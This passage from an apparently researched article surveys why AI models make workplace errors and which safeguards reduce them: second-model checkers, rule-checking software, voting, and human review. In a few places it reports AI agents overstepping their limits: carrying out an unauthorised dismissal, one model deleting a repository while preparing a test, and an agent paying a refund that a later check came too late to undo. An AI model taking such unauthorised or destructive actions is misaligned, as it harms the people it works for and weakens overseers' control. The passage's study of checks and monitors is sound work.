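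| Claude Opus 4.8 takes an analyst for the controller | Information that does not reach the answer | No one examined the inside of the model |
| Grok's payroll error stays at $28.93 | A repeated miscalculation, or a faulty answer key | Missing instructions can't explain it, because the prompt gave the formulas |

Only some of the five causes are easy to test from outside the model. If a model gets a question right after the user pastes in a document, the missing text was at least part of the problem. If an expert reviews a failed task and finds that the answer key is wrong, the model did not make the error. These two causes are the best supported because someone can change one thing and see whether the failure disappears.

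The argument that training rewards cause these errors is strong in theory, and the experiment by He and colleagues supports it for one small model. It is harder to show that rewards caused a particular failure at work. A model that carries out an unauthorised dismissal may have learned that finished tasks earn more reward than halted ones, or it may have given the handbook too little weight. Developers could test this by comparing versions of a frontier model trained with different penalties, but none of these studies did so, and none measured what share of professional errors each cause accounts for.

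## What lowers error rates where prompts do not?

Microsoft gave no figures for the safeguards it describes, but other researchers have measured several similar ones. The most useful safeguards give the model something it lacked, such as a test it would not have run or a document it had not seen. Human review catches the widest range of errors, but it can take nearly as much effort as doing the work.

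### Same models, different checks

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept seven coding models fixed and changed only how and when their work was checked. They compared 17 designs on about 30 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks. In some designs, the model had to check its own work. In others, a second, inexpensive model examined the result, ran its own tests and sent back its findings so the first model could fix any errors. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

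| Who checks, and when | Command-line tasks | Software repairs | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, told to in its first instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| The model, reminded during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| The model, sent back when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.76 times |
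| A second model, before the work is accepted | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The models solved 55.1% of the command-line tasks without an added check, and the best design with a second model removed about a fifth of the failures.

One task was to replace an old COBOL program with a Python version. Qwen3.7-Max's version passed all of the model's own tests. The reviewing model tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old one left it out, which broke the record format. Qwen3.7-Max then fixed the fault. By contrast, an instruction to verify once led Qwen3.7-Max to delete a repository while preparing another test, and it failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

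The gains varied between models. The best design for software repairs raised Kimi K2.7 Code's accuracy by 17 points but did not improve Qwen3.7-Max's. All seven models came from Chinese companies, and most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the reviewing model. The researchers chose tasks partly because they left room for improvement, so the effect on ordinary work may be smaller.

Some checks only stop a bad result from going out. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), a separate call to the same model read the end of each simulated customer-service conversation. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 right ones, and each check cost less than a cent. The agents failed so often that about four in ten of the accepted results were still wrong. A rejection also came too late to undo a refund the agent had already paid.

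A checker can also choose among several attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a small model picked the best of five attempts at each command-line task, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 74.7% to 79.4%. This too removed about a fifth of the failures, but it requires paying for five attempts per task.

### Rules that ordinary software can check

An ordinary program usually checks exact rules better than a model does. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes software that checks data a model has extracted from documents. The software looks for each value in the source, checks that an invoice's lines add up to the total, and confirms that the invoice date comes before the due date. Checking the total can catch an invented figure that a second model might accept as plausible.

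*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) compared two OpenAI models with a simple program as checkers of 24 files of evidence about computer networks, each with one planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot. Both models accepted all 24 files, while the program rejected them all and accepted six clean ones. The comparison favoured the program, because the researchers had written its rules for exactly these defects and hadn't told the models what to look for.

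Software checks can remove a large share of failures. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) cites a study of programs for industrial controllers. Adding a syntax checker, a compiler and a tool that tests the program's logic raised the success rate from 47% to 72%, eliminating almost half of the failures.

Their own experiment shows that such checks can miss simulations that run normally but give wrong answers. Of the 108 simulations of manufacturing systems that a frontier agent built, 93 were valid and 15 had this fault. Only comparison with correct reference simulations revealed all 15. A company rarely has a correct version to compare with, but a second, independent version can also help. When the agent rebuilt a published simulation of a welding workshop, comparing the two exposed an error in the experts' original.

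The checks can be faulty. In *Maat* (2026), software that checked work passing between agents halted it 94 times, and 35 of those halts were false alarms caused by defects in the checks. In hospital triage, 17 of 22 halts were false alarms, compared with one of 18 in online retail. A clinic where most halts were false alarms would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

Someone also has to decide which rules a program can check. A program can tell whether a reply went out within three days by comparing two timestamps, but deciding whether the reply was tactful requires judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models sort rules poorly. Some leave too many to code and miss violations, and others add expense by using a model to judge questions that simple arithmetic could answer.

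### Formats, tools and sources

A required format probably prevented format errors in WorkBench, and it can also expose other errors. A model that rewrites a whole contract can drop a clause without triggering a warning. If the model instead has to quote the passage it wants to replace, software can reject the edit when the quotation doesn't match the file, as *Look Before You Leap* (2026) explains. The new wording can still be wrong, but the rest of the contract stays as it was.

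Better tools and sources help when the model lacks feedback or facts. They roughly halved the marks GPT-5.5 lost in the office-file tests and corrected at least two thirds of the repeated errors in Tran's test. Plans written for each task also help. In the customer-service study, they raised success by about 7 points compared with shuffled text of the same length, though the true gain could be between about 1 and 13 points.

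Retrieval alone does not make a tool reliable. Kothari, whose company Tallyfy sells workflow software, cites a 2024 Stanford test in which one legal research tool was wrong more than 17% of the time and another more than 34%. Both made far fewer errors than a general chatbot. The tools have probably improved since, but a lawyer still has to open the cited case.

### Training on the failing task

Training can remove errors that persist despite a warning in the prompt, as *Found in Conversation* showed for requests that arrive in pieces. But the developer first has to know about the failure and have many examples with correct answers. If the answer key is wrong, the model will learn the error. The developer also has to test the new model on fresh tasks, since a better score on the old ones may only mean that it has learned those answers. Tasks that used to work need retesting too, because upgrades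 can break them. A law firm that rents a frontier model usually can't do any of this itself, so it has to report the error and wait for the developer to fix it.

### Three models can be wrong together

Taking the majority answer from several models can lower the error rate if the models err independently. Suppose three such models each get 20% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. Exactly two are wrong 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) and all three 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, a little over half the error rate of a single model.

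Now suppose that three quarters of each model's errors are common to all three. All three models are then wrong together on 15% of decisions. On the remaining 85%, each is wrong about 5.9% of the time (0.05/0.85), and the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. Overall, the majority is wrong 15.8% of the time, and adding more models hardly helps:

| Models voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, three quarters of errors shared |
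|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 15.0% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as voters are added, the error rate approaches the probability that a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right, which is 15% here. If no shared cause is ever that strong, the vote still approaches the right answer, but more slowly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a similar theory to the votes of 28 language models and used it to choose how many votes to require. For example, a simple majority may be too few if wrongly approving a payment costs more than wrongly holding it.

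In the Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues, a vote among the models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on nearly every question. Part of the shortfall may come from giving weak models' votes the same weight as those of strong ones.

Voting among repeated answers from one model can also give poor results. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a small open model's score on one task in checking maths solutions fell from 76% to 32% with voting. Something else must also have differed between the two conditions, because voting alone can't explain a drop that large. A majority vote usually lowers accuracy only on questions the model gets right less than half the time, so a model that averages 76% should still score above 50%.

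Voting helps when the errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between models can identify right answers better than models trained to grade reasoning, and attributes this to errors that are less closely related.

Pooling what several reviewers find works better than voting on it, because pooling keeps errors that only one reviewer notices. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model again turned up no more errors. However, the 11 listed systems produced 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, presumably with many duplicates. Someone would have to sort through them, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

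### What human review costs

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls the effort of checking a "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), which the Kansas Press Association republished. People who write something usually know when it is finished, but those who check it don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. They have to correct any error they find and then check again. When they find none, the effort can feel wasted, and their attention may slip over time.

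Feigh links the term to a 2026 information-systems conference paper, but much of the article's evidence is older. In a 2025 trial it cites, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. Newer tools have since replaced the ones they used. Feigh says the studies do not establish a universal verification "tax". Futurism nevertheless claimed in the headline of its report on the article that errors were erasing any productivity gains (Wilkins, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, 2026).

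Many of the surveys on this subject come from companies with something to sell:

- Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) surveyed 6,000 people who work mainly on computers. They also reported spending 6.4 hours a week supplying context, supervising and correcting AI, and switching between tools. Glean sells software that connects AI to company data, and it blames missing context for much of the loss.
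- Sage, which sells accounting software, puts the time needed for verifying and correcting at perhaps 15 hours a week or more, according to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*.
- BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, surveyed 1,150 US employees with Stanford researchers in 2025. In the previous month, 40% had received "workslop", meaning AI-made work that looks finished but is of little use. Each case took about two hours to rework, according to Scott, in *The Workslop Crisis*, an article from Workday, which sells personnel and finance software.

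Surveys by organisations that don't sell AI software are more favourable. Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 US adults for *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026). A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, but 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. In a survey by Gallup, a polling and consulting firm, frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, and most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). All of these figures are people's own estimates, and the developers in the 2025 trial got theirs badly wrong.

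The surveys may also understate how much effort proper review would take, because many people skip it. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant does not necessarily help them catch errors. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI answers. Their overall accuracy was about the same with or without an assistant, but people working alone caught 36.7% of the AI's mistakes, while those with an assistant caught 20.6%.

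### When checking is cheap

Checking takes little effort when a right result is much easier to recognise than to produce. A programmer with a good set of tests can run them in minutes and reuse them on the next version. Even then, someone has to understand the results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked an agent's code that contained a planted defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 checks that produced evidence of it, but failed to fix it in four of those 30.

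Suppose a job takes a person an hour by hand, and a model gets it wrong one time in five, in which case the person has to redo it. If a ten-minute check catches every error, the job takes 22 minutes of human time on average (10 + 0.2 × 60). If the check takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, and doing the job by hand is faster.

Legal work can involve both kinds of check. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute, but judging whether it supports the argument means reading it, which is a large part of the original job. Above the Law quotes a study concluding that, for this reason, AI's net value in legal practice will often be negligible. This is plausible for a court filing in which every sentence needs checking, but too broad if it includes work such as finding a document that a lawyer can recognise at once.

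A company can reduce the cost of review by checking only a sample once a model has a good record. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests stopping review of a type of task once the number of checked results in a row without an error reaches three divided by the acceptable error rate. For an error rate of 1%, that means 300 results. The count should start again when the model changes.

Some errors remain even with these measures. Software can block a dismissal that lacks an authorised signature, but no automatic test can determine whether a consultant's recommendation follows from mixed evidence.

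Omissions also remain, and in Litvak's test they accounted for all seven errors that every system missed. One paper was missing its statements about advance registration of the study and about reporting every measure, which Litvak had deleted, and no system flagged their absence. A checklist can catch an omission only if it includes the missing item.
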